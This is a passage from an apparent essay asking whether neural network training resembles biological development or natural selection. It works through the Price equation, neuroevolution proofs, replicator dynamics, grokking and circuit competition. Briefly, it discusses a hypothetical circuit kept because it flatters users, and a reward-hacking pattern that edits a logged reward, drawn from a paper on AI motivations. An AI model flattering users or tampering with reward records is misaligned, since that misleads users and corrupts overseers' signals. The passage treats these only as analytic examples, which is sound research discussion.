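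The team could produce both human effects by adding a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the first language. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026), a small follow-up, found that the same kind of penalty barely changed how a model represented sentences internally. The study ran each condition only once and always introduced the second language at the same point, so its result can't confirm or refute a critical period.

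The two main findings may be compatible. Blur removes fine detail that the first layers of a vision network need. A second language may be more like the upside-down images, a change that a flexible network can adapt to. Either way, early experience can permanently affect a network, as it does an animal, but ordinary language-model training has no set schedule that makes learning harder as training goes on.

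### Everything after the written specification

The studies so far assume that development happens during the training run. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) give a reason for this assumption in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*. Their title adapts the same Dobzhansky sentence that Saphra adapted, but they apply it to the history of the whole research field and class the training run as development.

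In this scheme, the written specification of an algorithm, usually a description in a research paper, is the counterpart of the genome. Development is everything that turns the specification into a trained model, including writing the code, running it and training the weights. Evolution happens in the population of published algorithms. Each year's papers differ from one another and contain ideas from earlier papers, and some ideas spread while others disappear.

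Kaznatcheev and Kording compare training to the way bodies cope with genetic change. Blood vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, so a mutation that changes the shape of a limb doesn't require a second mutation to reroute its blood supply. Similarly, a researcher who changes a neural network's architecture doesn't have to work out new weights by hand, because gradient descent fits them to the new design. This makes it easier to try new ideas, just as flexible development makes it easier for a species to evolve.

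Kaznatcheev and Kording find the same pattern in other software. In 2002, Kording had to derive the gradients for his networks with calculus and program them separately from the loss, and any mismatch between the two could ruin the model. In 2022, Kaznatcheev needed to write only the loss, and a program worked out the gradients. They treat this automatic step as an early level of development because it happens before the network receives any data. Programs that search for a good learning rate are a middle level, and training the weights is the last.

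The scheme explains how a few pages of description can lead to billions of weights, much as a compact genome leads to a brain. But Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that they don't know exactly what passes from one generation of papers to the next, or whether the evolving units are papers or scientists. Their definition also works best for a model that starts from random weights, because a model that starts from another model's weights inherits a great deal that isn't in any written description.

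### An inherited recipe and an adult stage

An animal develops from a genome that natural selection shaped in its ancestors, while a pretraining run usually starts from random weights and an architecture that engineers designed. Random weights aren't quite a blank slate. Ge and colleagues found features in an untrained network that responded to particular tokens, but these features weren't inherited from an ancestor, and they gradually faded during training.

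Kaznatcheev and Kording can reply that the architecture has ancestors too, as does the method for choosing the random weights. That explains where the recipe came from, but it doesn't show that the recipe has as much influence as a genome. Mayr's young cowbird recognises its own kind more through inheritance than upbringing. Michaelov and colleagues found nearly the reverse when three different architectures trained on the same text made almost the same predictions. They suggest that the phases may come mainly from the task of predicting the next word. If so, the sequence comes mostly from the regularities of written language, and the network's design contributes much less to it than a genome does to an embryo's growth. The design still matters, since size determined which OLMo 2 models got past the position shortcut, but the design seems to limit what a network can learn more than it supplies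 the content.

Training also lacks an adult stage. The Pythia runs stopped at step 143,000 because their developers chose that length. Engineers often reduce the learning rate near the planned end, which makes the weights settle, but they can raise it again and continue. They can also rewind a run or branch it, as Constantinescu and colleagues did when they continued training the same first-language model with and without the penalty.

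Many fish grow for as long as they live, so growth without a fixed end is only a minor objection to calling training development. Branching has a rough parallel in plants, since a gardener can take several cuttings from one shrub. Rewinding is harder to match, because no animal can return to the exact state it was in a year ago. Laboratory evolution comes closer. Microbiologists freeze samples of a bacterial population and can restart its evolution from any of them.

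### Could a population go through the same stages?

Ordered stages are weaker evidence of development than they seem, because a changing population can also produce them. Kaznatcheev and Kording describe such stages in the history of neural networks. Networks of the 1960s couldn't solve nonlinear problems, those of the 1980s recognised handwritten digits, by the 1990s one played backgammon well, and in 2012 they could recognise objects in photographs. Later designs built on earlier ones and simple problems generally came first, but no single network went through the whole sequence.

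Runs with different seeds match closely, as embryos of one species do, but this match is also compatible with evolution. Although chance affects evolution, separate populations under similar pressures can evolve in similar ways. If the early phases come from the statistics of text, a population of language models that changed only through random mutation and selection would probably go through some of them too. Learning which words are common is a simple change that improves predictions almost everywhere, so any process that rewards better prediction is likely to produce it early.

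A better test is whether the change occurs in an individual or in the make-up of a population. Among the finches of Daphne Major, the make-up of the population changed. In a pretraining run, a single network changes, which biologists would call transformational change. Ge and colleagues could follow the same features as they strengthened and gradually changed direction over tens of thousands of steps. By this test, a run would count as development even if it had no recognisable stages.

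Gradient descent is less clearly development at the level of a model's features. Ge and colleagues studied how a model matches a verb to its subject in phrases such as "the teachers near the desk are", and found that three features in turn contributed most to the right answer. The network was a single individual throughout, but the relative importance of its many features changed during training.

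## Does gradient descent meet the conditions for selection?

Several researchers have proved that gradient descent and simple forms of natural selection follow the same path on average. One of them argues that many training methods simulate evolution faithfully once engineers add the right kind of noise. But pretraining changes a single network, which might seem to rule out calling it a kind of natural selection. Whether the proofs make training a case of selection depends on what selection requires.

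### Three conditions and a classroom

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known list of requirements for natural selection in 1970. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation). Some variants must survive and reproduce more than others (differential reproduction). Offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference (inheritance). The list doesn't include genes, and Lewontin applied it to molecules and cells as well as to animals. Grimmer (2026) argues in *Direct From Darwin* that neural networks could evolve in the full sense, because Darwin's theory applies to anything that meets these conditions.

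Variation is the main difficulty for a single training run, which has only one setting of the weights at any moment. In a large run many machines may hold copies, but the training program keeps them the same. Selection needs some variants to reproduce more than others, and here there is only one. The weights after a step are almost the same as the weights before it, but that similarity isn't clearly inheritance. A finch also resembles the finch it was yesterday, and biologists don't call that inheritance, because no parent has passed anything to an offspring.

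Lewontin later distinguished two ways in which a collection of things can change. In variational change, the members stay as they are while their proportions shift, as happened among the finches of Daphne Major. In transformational change, each member changes. The stars, for example, change as a group because every star goes through much the same life history. Darwin's theory of evolution was variational, while Lamarck's, in which offspring inherit changes their parents acquired, was transformational.

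In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the contrast with a classroom in which every child reads at the third-grade level. One explanation is that the school admitted only children who could already read that well. Another is how each child learned to read. The admission test explains why the room contains only children who read at that level, but it doesn't explain why any particular child can, which is due to the lessons that child had.

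A researcher explaining why a language model can add two numbers would describe how its weights changed during training, much like the explanation about lessons. The admission test would be the right comparison if engineers had trained twenty models and released the one that added best. Selection among whole models does happen, but gradient descent alone doesn't produce it.

### Splitting a change into two parts

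Variational and transformational change can occur together, so biologists need a way to measure how much each contributes. In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that does this. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives the equation from little more than the definition of an average.

Suppose that a population contains several types. Type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has the trait value θᵢ. Its relative fitness, wᵢ, is the number of offspring its members leave divided by the average for the whole population, so the average of w is 1. In the next generation the type's share is qᵢwᵢ. Its offspring may also differ from their parents, by an amount Δθᵢ. The new average is therefore

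new mean = Σ qᵢwᵢ(θᵢ + Δθᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. Subtracting the old mean, Σ qᵢθᵢ, leaves

change in mean = (Σ qᵢwᵢθᵢ − Σ qᵢθᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔθᵢ

The part in brackets is the average of w times θ, minus the average of θ. Because the average of w is 1, this is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when members with high trait values leave more offspring. The rest is the average change between parent and offspring, with each type counted according to its fitness. The result is the Price equation:

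change in mean trait = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

The covariance is the selection term, which measures variational change, and E(w Δθ) is the transformation term. The equation requires no assumptions about genes, environments or causes, so it holds for any collection whose average changes.

Suppose, for example, that a finch population has three equally common types, with bills 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 centimetres deep and relative fitness 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Offspring inherit their parents' bill depth exactly, so the transformation term is zero. The average of fitness times bill depth, w times θ, is (0.72 + 1.00 + 1.32) / 3, or 1.0133. The old mean was 1.0, so selection has raised it by 0.0133 centimetres.

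A covariance always equals the variance multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting line. Fitness rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 centimetres of bill, so the slope is 2. The variance of the bills, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.00667, and 2 × 0.00667 is again 0.0133.

Suppose a network has a single weight, set at 1.0, and its performance improves with a slope of 2 as the weight increases, so its loss has a gradient of −2. With a learning rate of 0.00667, gradient descent moves the weight to 1.0133. The learning rate plays the same role here as the variance did for the finches, and the weight moves by the same amount as the finches' average did.

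| | Three types of finch | One network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 0.00667 | 0 |
| Selection term, Cov(w, θ) | 0.0133 | 0 |
| Transformation term, E(w Δθ) | 0 | 0.0133 |
| New mean | 1.0133 | 1.0133 |

The network's selection term would always be zero, because a collection with one member has no variance. That member's fitness is also the average fitness, so its relative fitness is exactly 1. The transformation term therefore accounts for the whole change. Counting the network's outputs or internal circuits as members, rather than the whole network, could give a different answer.

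### Why random mutation climbs a slope

Buckman's hillside gave the general idea of why the finches and the network match in this example, and a simpler case shows why the average step follows the gradient. In this case, an organism splits into an exact copy of itself and a mutant, and only one of them survives. Its genome is a list of numbers, like a network's weights. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive.

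If survival were random, the lineage would wander, and its average movement would be zero. Selection makes uphill mutations survive a little more often than downhill ones. Mutations to the left and right of the slope still survive equally often, so they cancel out. On average, the lineage therefore moves straight up the slope, which is the direction of a gradient step.

The argument also works for a larger population if each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. It works for many mutations at once if the members mix their genes thoroughly and no mutation affects the value of another. All these versions require fitness to depend only on the organism's own genome, which is often not true in real populations. When males are scarce, for instance, parents who have sons get more grandchildren, so the value of having sons depends on how many other parents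 have them. The argument also doesn't cover one species splitting into two.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, worked out how large the average step is for a neural network. Their program adds a small random number to every weight and measures the loss again. If the loss has not risen, it keeps the mutated network. If the loss has risen, it usually goes back to the old one, but it sometimes keeps the mutant anyway, with probability

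e^(−β × rise in loss)

where β is a number that sets how strict the program is.

The case of one weight shows where the gradient comes from. Suppose the loss rises with slope g as the weight goes up, and call the mutation ε. Mutations come from a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ². When ε is negative, the loss falls, and the program always accepts. When ε is positive, the loss rises by about gε, and the program rejects the mutation with a probability of about βgε. If it accepted everything, the average move would be zero. Each uphill mutation has a size of ε and a probability βgε of rejection, so rejections take away βgε² on average. The average of ε² is σ², and only half of all mutations go uphill. Hence

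average move = −(βσ²/2) × g

This is the rule for gradient descent, with βσ²/2 as the learning rate. The same calculation holds for any number of weights and any architecture.

The result is exact only in the limit where mutations shrink to nothing, so Whitelam and colleagues checked it with mutations of ordinary size. They trained a network of 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine wave, accepting only mutations that didn't raise the loss. Under this rule, the average step is in the direction of the gradient but has a fixed length, so they compared it with a version of gradient descent that also takes fixed-length steps. Averaging the weights over 100 independent runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. The match got worse as the mutations got bigger. In another test, with a less strict rule, a single run looked very little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000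 runs followed its path.

Whitelam and colleagues point out that their method needs no population, since it works on one network at a time. But at every step the program makes a mutated copy of the network and keeps either the original or the copy. This is selection in a population of two, because the copy inherits nearly everything from the original, the two differ, and the better one is more likely to survive.

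Lewontin's conditions require actual variants, and gradient descent doesn't produce them, since backpropagation needs only the one network that exists. Finding the gradient could be described as comparing every possible small change and choosing the best. But the variants in that comparison are hypothetical, like a finch that might have hatched with a deeper bill, and so they leave no offspring.

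The two processes also differ in their noise, even though their average paths agree. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the random choice of a batch of text. Suppose that two weights both have an average gradient of zero, but any text that pushes one of them up also pushes the other up. Gradient descent will then jiggle the two weights together, while random mutation will jiggle them independently, because the mutations don't depend on the data.

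Even the agreement of the averages is less remarkable than it sounds. If a process tries small changes equally in all directions, only the local slope can give it a preferred direction. Its average movement can do little except follow the slope or have no overall direction. The swimming of *E. coli* resembles gradient descent for the same reason.

### The best of many mutants

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, began with a population genetics model of real organisms. The model assumes that selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each useful mutation has time to spread through the whole population on its own merits. It also assumes that organisms carry a single copy of each gene. Kucharavy and colleagues turned this model into a family of training programs that, at each step, try several random changes to the weights, score each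 change separately and keep the best.

If an evolutionary algorithm tries many random mutants of a model's weights and keeps the one with the lowest loss, the change it keeps provably approaches a step of gradient descent as the number of mutants grows without limit. The proof requires a smooth loss, a nonzero gradient and very small steps. Under these conditions, the loss is almost linear near the current weights, so the point with the lowest loss within a fixed distance lies in the direction opposite the gradient. With enough mutants, one will land close to that point.

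Finding a direction close to the gradient by random trials takes an enormous number of tries. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. With two weights, one direction in six is within 30 degrees of it, and with three weights, about one in 15 is. With 100 weights, the formula gives about one in 10³¹. The researchers call it unrealistic to come that close in any larger network, and a language model has billions of weights.

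They nevertheless trained a network of 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits with only 20 mutants per step, using the settings that had worked for gradient descent. After 800 steps it was right more than 60% of the time. They argue that a mutant can improve the network without matching the gradient. Even gradient descent steps in varying directions when its batches are small. With batches of four images, the steps it would take from the same weights were most often about 80 degrees apart. Many directions therefore lead to some improvement, and a handful of mutants will usually include one.

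This is good evidence that selection can train a small network. It is weaker evidence that selection and gradient descent are the same process, because the helpful changes were no more aligned with each other than random directions are. With 20 mutants, both methods lower the loss, but the proof that they take the same step applies to a population too large for any computer to hold.

### One law for finches, coins and networks

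Frank's claim is broader. He rewrites the Price equation as a general law of learning:

change = (metric × force) + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance. The metric determines how far a given force moves things in each direction. Bias is any movement the current slope doesn't cause, such as momentum from earlier steps. For the finches, the force was 2 and the metric was the variance of their bills, 0.00667. In plain gradient descent, the force is the gradient and the metric is the learning rate. Frank shows that the same pattern fits Newton's method, a classic technique for finding the top or bottom of a curve, and nearly every algorithm engineers use to train networks.

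This seems to conflict with the table comparing the finches with the network. Frank puts the whole gradient step in the part of the law that comes from the selection term, whereas the Price equation, applied literally, puts it in the transformation term. His reason is that the metric and the force are enough to calculate the step. The metric is called covariance when a population supplies it, but the arithmetic is the same when it comes from somewhere else.

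The arithmetic is the same, but Frank gets from selection to gradient descent by shrinking the population to a single point. When its members all coincide, the slope of fitness among them becomes an ordinary gradient, but the variance falls to zero. Because the gradient is multiplied by that variance, the population stops moving. To get it moving again, Frank replaces the variance with a metric from another source. He acknowledges that natural processes set this metric in biology, while somebody chooses it in a learning algorithm.

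His law also covers Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to come up heads three times in four, and both possibilities seem equally likely. The coin lands heads. The probability of that result was 0.5 if the coin is fair and 0.75 if it is loaded. Dividing each probability by their average, 0.625, gives 0.8 and 1.2, which are also the relative fitnesses of the small-billed and large-billed finches. Multiplying the initial beliefs by these numbers lowers the belief that the coin is fair from 50% to 40% and raises the belief that it is loaded from 50% to 60%.

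The two hypotheses about the coin do not reproduce, but the change is still variational because each hypothesis stays the same and only its share of belief changes. By that measure, revising one's opinion of a coin resembles natural selection more than gradient descent does, although all three obey Frank's law.

Frank suggests how training could involve something like a population. When the noise from small batches is large compared with the gradient, the weights fluctuate around their path and, over time, sample many nearby settings. He compares these settings to a population spread out in space. However, they never exist at the same time, and none leaves more copies than another. The program changes each setting into the next, which is again transformational change.

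### Gradient descent with genetic drift

Grimmer thinks both Frank and Whitelam's team left out too much biology. Whitelam's team took their rule for accepting mutations from physics, where β is the inverse of a temperature, and Grimmer objects that evolution has no such temperature. He also argues that Frank's law can sort any algorithm into parts but can't show whether real evolution could work that way. He therefore starts from an asexual population and asks which training methods describe it correctly.

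Each generation in his model goes through selection, which multiplies the number of each type by its fitness, and then mutation, which spreads every type out a little. Tracking the whole population soon becomes too complicated, so Grimmer follows a small group whose members cluster around an average genome in a bell curve. If the group is narrow enough, selection moves its average by

variance of the group × slope of log fitness

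The formula for how selection changes a group's average genome describes a gradient step. The network's weights correspond to the average genome, and the learning rate corresponds to the group's variance. As in the Price equation, a group whose members are all identical doesn't respond to selection.

Mutation makes the group wider in every generation, and after a while it is too wide for the formula to hold. Grimmer's solution is to narrow it by picking a smaller group at random from within it and following that one. The smaller group's average will usually differ a little from the average of the larger one, so each choice adds a random jump. Biologists call such random shifts genetic drift. The size of the jump is fixed by a fact about averages. If people in a crowd are sorted into groups, the variance of height in the whole crowd equals the variance within the groups plus the variance between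 the groups' averages. Whatever variation the smaller group loses has to reappear as drift. This gives Grimmer's noise rule, in its simplest form:

variance of the noise = mutation variance − (new learning rate − old learning rate)

Suppose mutation adds a variance of 0.001 each generation and an engineer cuts the learning rate from 0.010 to 0.008. The noise must then have a variance of 0.003. If the learning rate stays constant, the noise only needs a variance of 0.001, equal to what mutation adds. The rule also limits how fast the learning rate can rise, because a group can't gain variation faster than mutation supplies it.

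Grimmer proves that gradient descent and many of its refinements become faithful simulations of evolution when they include this noise. The noise already present in training is not a substitute. In his scheme, a random batch of data corresponds to a change of environment, as if one generation of birds hatched in a desert and the next in a swamp, and drift must be added separately. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so an ordinary run lacks some of the noise that the rule requires.

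Adam, a very widely used version of gradient descent, needs more than added noise to match an evolving population. It keeps a running average of past gradients and adds this to each step, so the weights can keep moving for a while after the slope has gone. A population can't do this, because it can only drift when no type is fitter than another. Grimmer fixes this by widening the population in the direction it has been moving. Past movement then strengthens the response to a current slope but can't move the population without one. He also had to stop Adam from using the current gradient to set the size of the current step, because a population's shape can't depend on terrain it hasn't reached yet. On a standard test with two variables, a curving ridge that plain gradient methods climb very slowly, both the original Adam and the altered version reached the top.

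The most popular training algorithm needs these changes before it can simulate an asexual population, so training and evolution are not the same process.

### Can one network stand for a population?

These proofs show that some simple populations, changing in very small steps, have the same expected path as gradient descent or one of its variants. Whitelam and colleagues, Kucharavy and colleagues, and Grimmer each start with mutants or a varied group, then prove that the survivor or the average moves as a gradient step would. This doesn't show that a training run contains a population, because something other than a population can make the same step.

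Grimmer's work suggests a reply. Biologists often describe a population by its average, and the finches' average bill size is a real property of the population even though it is a single number. A network's weights could likewise be the average of a population, with the learning rate representing how much its members vary. On this view, the weights can describe a population without showing its individual members.

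An ordinary training run contains no population, though its weights can represent a population's average and gradient descent calculates where that average would move. In Grimmer's scheme, one run follows only one line of descent, so recovering the whole population would take many runs, each weighted by the fitness it had accumulated. Other computer models do contain a population. Avida, which biologists use for experiments on evolution, meets Lewontin's conditions even though it is software. Its organisms are programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, and thousands of different ones can exist at once.

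One consequence of this difference is that selection can move a population only in directions in which its members differ, while gradient descent can move a network in any direction in which the loss has a slope. Among the invented finches, selection can make deep bills more common, but without mutation no bird will ever have a bill deeper than 1.1 centimetres, so the average can't pass that figure. Selection also uses up the variation it depends on, and after one generation the variance has fallen from 0.00667 to 0.00649. The network's weight passes 1.1 on the eighth step if the slope stays the same, because the learning rate is a setting in a program and training doesn't use it up.

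Sometimes a population has an advantage over gradient descent. Grimmer describes a maze in which every genome in the corridors is equally fit and every genome in the walls dies. The only exit leads to higher fitness. The gradient is zero inside a corridor, so gradient descent without noise never moves. A large population loses the members that hit the walls, but the rest spread along the corridors as mutations accumulate, and some eventually reach the exit. This doesn't depend on luck, because a large enough population covers every route.

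A population's average can also differ from every one of its members. Suppose an island has only very small and very large seeds, and half of its finches have bills 0.8 centimetres deep while the other half have bills 1.2 centimetres deep. The average of 1.0 suits neither kind of seed, but the population would still do well because no bird has a bill of that size. A network, however, has only one set of weights. If those weights are the average of two good solutions, the network may be bad at the task. The proofs avoid this problem only by assuming that the population stays close together.

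Knowledge about the landscape that evolution and gradient descent both move through does carry over from one field to the other. Kucharavy and colleagues used it to examine a common belief about training, that a network copes better with new data if it ends in a flat place, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Evolutionary theory has a different account, in which an organism in a flat place tolerates mutations because it has backups for its important parts. The researchers trained networks on eight of the ten digits and tested them on all ten. Networks in flatter places were better at recognising blurred and damaged images, as the idea of backups predicts, but no better with the digits they hadn't seen. The comparison with evolution produced a useful prediction about networks trained by gradient descent, and it needed only a landscape with the same shape, not a population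 of networks.

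## Can selection take place inside a single training run?

Pretraining has no population of networks to select from, but one individual can contain a population of smaller parts. The human body contains several such populations, so biologists already know of processes in which selection among the body's parts is also part of the body's development.

### Selection within one body

The immune system is the clearest case. B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, each carry antibodies of a single shape. Random cutting and joining of genes produces these shapes as the cells form, so the body has millions of them before it meets an infection. When a virus arrives, the few cells whose antibodies happen to stick to it begin to divide. Their antibody genes mutate much faster than other genes, and the daughter cells that bind the virus most tightly get more of the signals they need to survive.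 After a few weeks, the person's antibodies fit the virus far better than at first.

B cells vary, inherit their parent cell's antibody and multiply at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. This selection is also part of one person's development. The improved cells die with the person, and the person's children start with a new random set.

The pruning of synapses, the connections between nerve cells and their targets, involves less copying. In a newborn mouse, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. Over about two weeks their synapses compete, partly through their activity, until only one nerve cell is still connected. The winning synapse survives without producing copies of itself.

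The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought learning by reward belonged with these processes. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever presses it more often, and Skinner called this selection by consequences. In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) sought a definition that covered evolution, the immune system and this kind of learning without becoming meaningless. Their definition requires variation, replication and interaction with an environment. Replication and interaction must alternate, so that how well a change fares in the environment affects how often it is copied afterward.

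Hull and colleagues describe the body as a container for the immune system, since the antibodies and the things they bind are both inside it. Learned behaviour isn't contained in the same way. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the lever and the food are outside the rat, although the lasting change is in its nervous system. Hull and colleagues also call all three processes "incredibly wasteful and inefficient", and think this waste is the main reason the processes can produce anything new.

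Behaviour has difficulty meeting the replication requirement for selection. A daughter B cell is a copy of its parent, but a rat's altered brain produces each lever press afresh rather than copying the previous one. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* replaces this requirement with recurrence, and treats an animal's behaviour as a population of acts. Learning then changes that population, so the rat presses the lever more and sniffs around the cage less.

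### Is being kept enough?

Whether selection needs copying matters to philosophers who study what gives a trait its function. On the traditional view, a zebra's stripes have the function of deterring biting flies because doing so helped striped ancestors leave more offspring. The philosopher Justin Garson thinks this view is too narrow. He proposes in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) that a trait's function is the activity that helped its bearer reproduce more, or be retained more, than others in its population. A surviving synapse can then have a function even though it never had offspring. Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson thinks the traditional theory can't account for the products of neural selection or of learning by reward.

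Outlasting others isn't enough to give a trait a function, since hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones and nobody thinks hardness is a pebble's function. Garson's theory avoids this problem by applying only within populations. Critics have attacked that restriction, and Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, answers them by defining a population as individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Synapses on one muscle fibre clearly meet this definition, while pebbles mostly don't. Pebbles do grind against each other, though, so the definition seems to allow for degrees.

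Another objection is that retention may be unnecessary. Ruth Millikan, who developed a version of the traditional theory, allows a new trait to take its function from the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the colour-changing mechanism evolved by natural selection to do that. A synapse could likewise get its function from an evolved mechanism that prunes synapses.

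The two views can disagree about the function of a circuit, a group of connected parts in a neural network that together do one job. Suppose a circuit survives training because it produces answers that flatter users, and the people scoring the answers like flattery. Flattery is then the circuit's function under Garson's theory, provided the circuits form a population, but it is a malfunction if the circuit's function comes from what the engineers built the training procedure to do.

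### Answers that compete for probability

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and these answers form something close to a population. These variants actually exist, unlike the small weight changes that gradient descent could have made.

The mathematics is simplest if the model can give only a few answers to a prompt. The model holds a number ηᵢ, called a logit, for each answer, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

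pᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ)

Let rᵢ be the reward for answer i and R = Σ pᵢrᵢ the mean reward. If each logit rises by a small amount δᵢ, the top of the fraction grows by a factor of 1 + δᵢ, while the bottom grows by a factor of 1 + D, where D = Σ pⱼδⱼ is the average rise. Hence

change in pᵢ = pᵢ(δᵢ − D)

Multiplying each change by its reward and adding up the results gives the change in the mean reward, Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − R)δᵢ. The ordinary gradient of the mean reward with respect to logit i is therefore pᵢ(rᵢ − R).

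The ordinary gradient gives the steepest improvement for a step of fixed size in the logits. The natural gradient gives the steepest improvement for a fixed amount of change in the probabilities themselves, so it has to undo the conversion from logits to probabilities. That is easy here. The slope pᵢ(rᵢ − R) is what the conversion formula gives when the rewards take the place of the δs. Undoing the conversion leaves the rewards, so under the natural gradient each logit rises in proportion to its answer's reward. Putting δᵢ = rᵢ into the formula gives

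change in pᵢ ∝ pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to describe how the shares of different types change in a large population where offspring are the same type as their parents. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) both make the connection.

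Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are correct. The mean reward is 0.5. The table gives the changes for a learning rate of 1, and a smaller rate shrinks them in proportion.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change under the natural gradient | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
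| Change under the ordinary gradient | −0.095 | +0.063 | +0.032 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the natural gradient moves the probabilities to 0.475, 0.315 and 0.210. B is still 1.5 times as likely as C, because two types with equal fitness keep the same ratio. The mean reward rises from 0.5 to 0.525. If the answers are the members of the population, this whole increase belongs in the selection term of the Price equation, since only the answers' shares change. But the network that produces the answers is still a single network that has been modified.

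The ordinary gradient instead adds −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10 to the logits, and the softmax then multiplies by the probabilities a second time. B gains 21% of its starting probability for each unit of learning rate and C only 16%, although they earned the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very small steps, the inferior options fall to zero probability, and whichever of the equally good options started ahead keeps increasing its lead.

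So rarity is a handicap under the ordinary gradient but not under the replicator equation. A mutation that gives its carriers 10% more offspring than average spreads by 10% per generation whether it has a hundred carriers or a million, whereas the ordinary gradient barely reinforces a good answer that the model hardly ever gives. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the algorithm from the replicator work avoids this loss of plasticity, which the softmax causes.

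Methods in use can be closer to the replicator equation than the ordinary gradient is. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, takes the replicator form as its step size approaches zero. In a real language model, however, all answers depend on the same weights instead of each having its own adjustable number, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of others.

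Like the rat's lever presses, the sampled answers don't replicate. The model writes each new batch with updated weights rather than copying it from the last one. The answers therefore form a population in the looser sense that requires only recurrence. Pretraining doesn't have even this kind of population, because the model writes no answers and the program compares its predictions with a fixed text.

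### Rival circuits

A population inside the network itself would be a better candidate for selection during pretraining. Work on this idea goes back at least to 2018, when Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image classifiers, deleted the connections with the smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to the values they had before training. These small subnetworks often did as well as the full network when retrained on their own, but did worse if they started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin called them winning lottery tickets, since a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that some are likely to start with values that train well.

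The researchers deleted weights themselves after training had finished, so the deletion wasn't selection among subnetworks during training, despite the comparison with a lottery. The experiment shows that some starting points are good, but not that the winning subnetwork beat rivals that could have done the same job.

Grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2022, is more like a contest. They trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks soon got every training example right but nearly all new examples wrong. Much later, in some cases after thousands of times as many training steps, they started to get new examples right too.

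In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind explained the delay as competition between two circuits. One memorises the examples and forms quickly, while the other does the arithmetic and forms slowly but reaches the same confidence in its answers with smaller weights. The training procedure included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so a circuit that needs larger weights is harder to keep. Memorising also requires larger weights with each extra example, but doing the arithmetic does not. From this the team correctly predicted that a network that had learned the arithmetic would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of examples.

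This satisfies much of Garson's definition. The circuits affect each other's chances, because once one of them gives the right answer there is little error left to strengthen the other, and weight decay wears away whatever training doesn't maintain. One circuit persists because of what it does. Neither makes copies of itself. (A similar rivalry exists between remembering an answer in the weights and reading it from the prompt.)

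*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning in large models. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions. The paper's example is a circuit that makes a robot reach for any rubbish in front of it. If reaching for rubbish earns a reward, training strengthens the circuits that caused the reaching. A pattern is selected when it gains influence, meaning that more of the AI's actions, in more situations, would have been different without it.

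The framework predicts that a pattern's influence will grow or shrink depending on the consequences of the actions it causes. For example, if training uses a separate copy of the reward, a pattern aimed at raising the reward recorded in a log file gains no influence by editing the file. It does gain influence if the easiest way to raise the logged number is to pass the tests that also determine the real reward. General patterns have an advantage over narrow ones because they receive updates from many kinds of task.

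The behavioral selection model is a way of reasoning about training and is not based on measurements of circuits. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that it leaves out some of the more concrete ways in which motivations arise. A toy model in *Physics of RL* illustrates an important one, in which a pattern may win because it improves faster than competing patterns, even if it was no better at the start.

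A circuit that outcompetes others by improving is itself changed, whereas selection did not alter the individual finches of Daphne Major. Gradient descent can increase a circuit's influence and change what it computes in the same step, as it did with the features that Ge and colleagues followed in Pythia. Selection is therefore only part of what happens to circuits. To measure how large a part, researchers would have to track each circuit across checkpoints and separate changes in its influence from changes in what it computes.

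### Choosing a character

The clearest case of selection inside a trained model comes from an experiment designed for the purpose. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, to behave as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. Each question began with a label, A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples of each character, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

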